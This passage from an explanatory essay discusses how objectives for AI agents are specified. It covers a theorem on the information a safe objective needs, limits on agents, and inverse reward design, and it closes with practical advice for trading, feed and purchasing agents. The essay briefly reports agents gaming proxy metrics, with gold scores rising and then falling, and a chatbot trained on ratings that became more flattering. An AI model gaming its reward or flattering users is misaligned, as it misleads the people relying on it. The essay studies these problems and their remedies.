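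The conclusion depends heavily on how rare safe outcomes are. Suppose the safety threshold is 0.5 on a scale where the best outcome scores 1, an agent with an arbitrary objective would score about 0.001, and *p* is one in a million. Then *D* is about 4 bits, and the minimum is 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. More might be needed in practice, but the theorem alone would not rule out a safe objective. The minimum reaches terabytes only if safe outcomes are extremely rare, and nobody has measured how rare they are. The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about others, although Marklund and colleagues extend it to groups of similar outcomes.

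There is better experimental evidence that limits help, including Gao and colleagues' finding that gold scores rose and then fell. But limits also reduce what an agent can achieve. Marklund and colleagues suggest that continuing to learn people's preferences might avoid this.

Hadfield-Menell's research takes this third approach. His diagnosis is close to Acemoglu's. According to Search Engine Journal's *AI Agents Will Game Your SEO Metrics*, he said in September 2026 that the much greater use of reinforcement learning since early 2025 had strengthened some unwanted behaviours, and that agents pursue their goals in a "sticky" way. Inverse reward design is meant to make an agent pursue its goal less rigidly by making it uncertain about what that goal is.

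The evidence for richer objectives is mixed, and learning from people helps only if they can judge the outcome. Inverse reward design worked in small simulations, and platforms have found that surveys and quality ratings can improve retention. But OpenAI's use of thumbs-up ratings helped make its chatbot more flattering.

For market agents, the choice depends mostly on how quickly the operator would learn about a mistake and whether it could be undone. A trading agent can do lasting damage within minutes, so limits on its orders have to come first. The operator of a feed can try a survey term on a small group of users and reverse the change after a month. The operator of a purchasing agent can combine all three approaches by setting a list of vetted suppliers and a spending limit, and revising the objective as returns and complaints come in.
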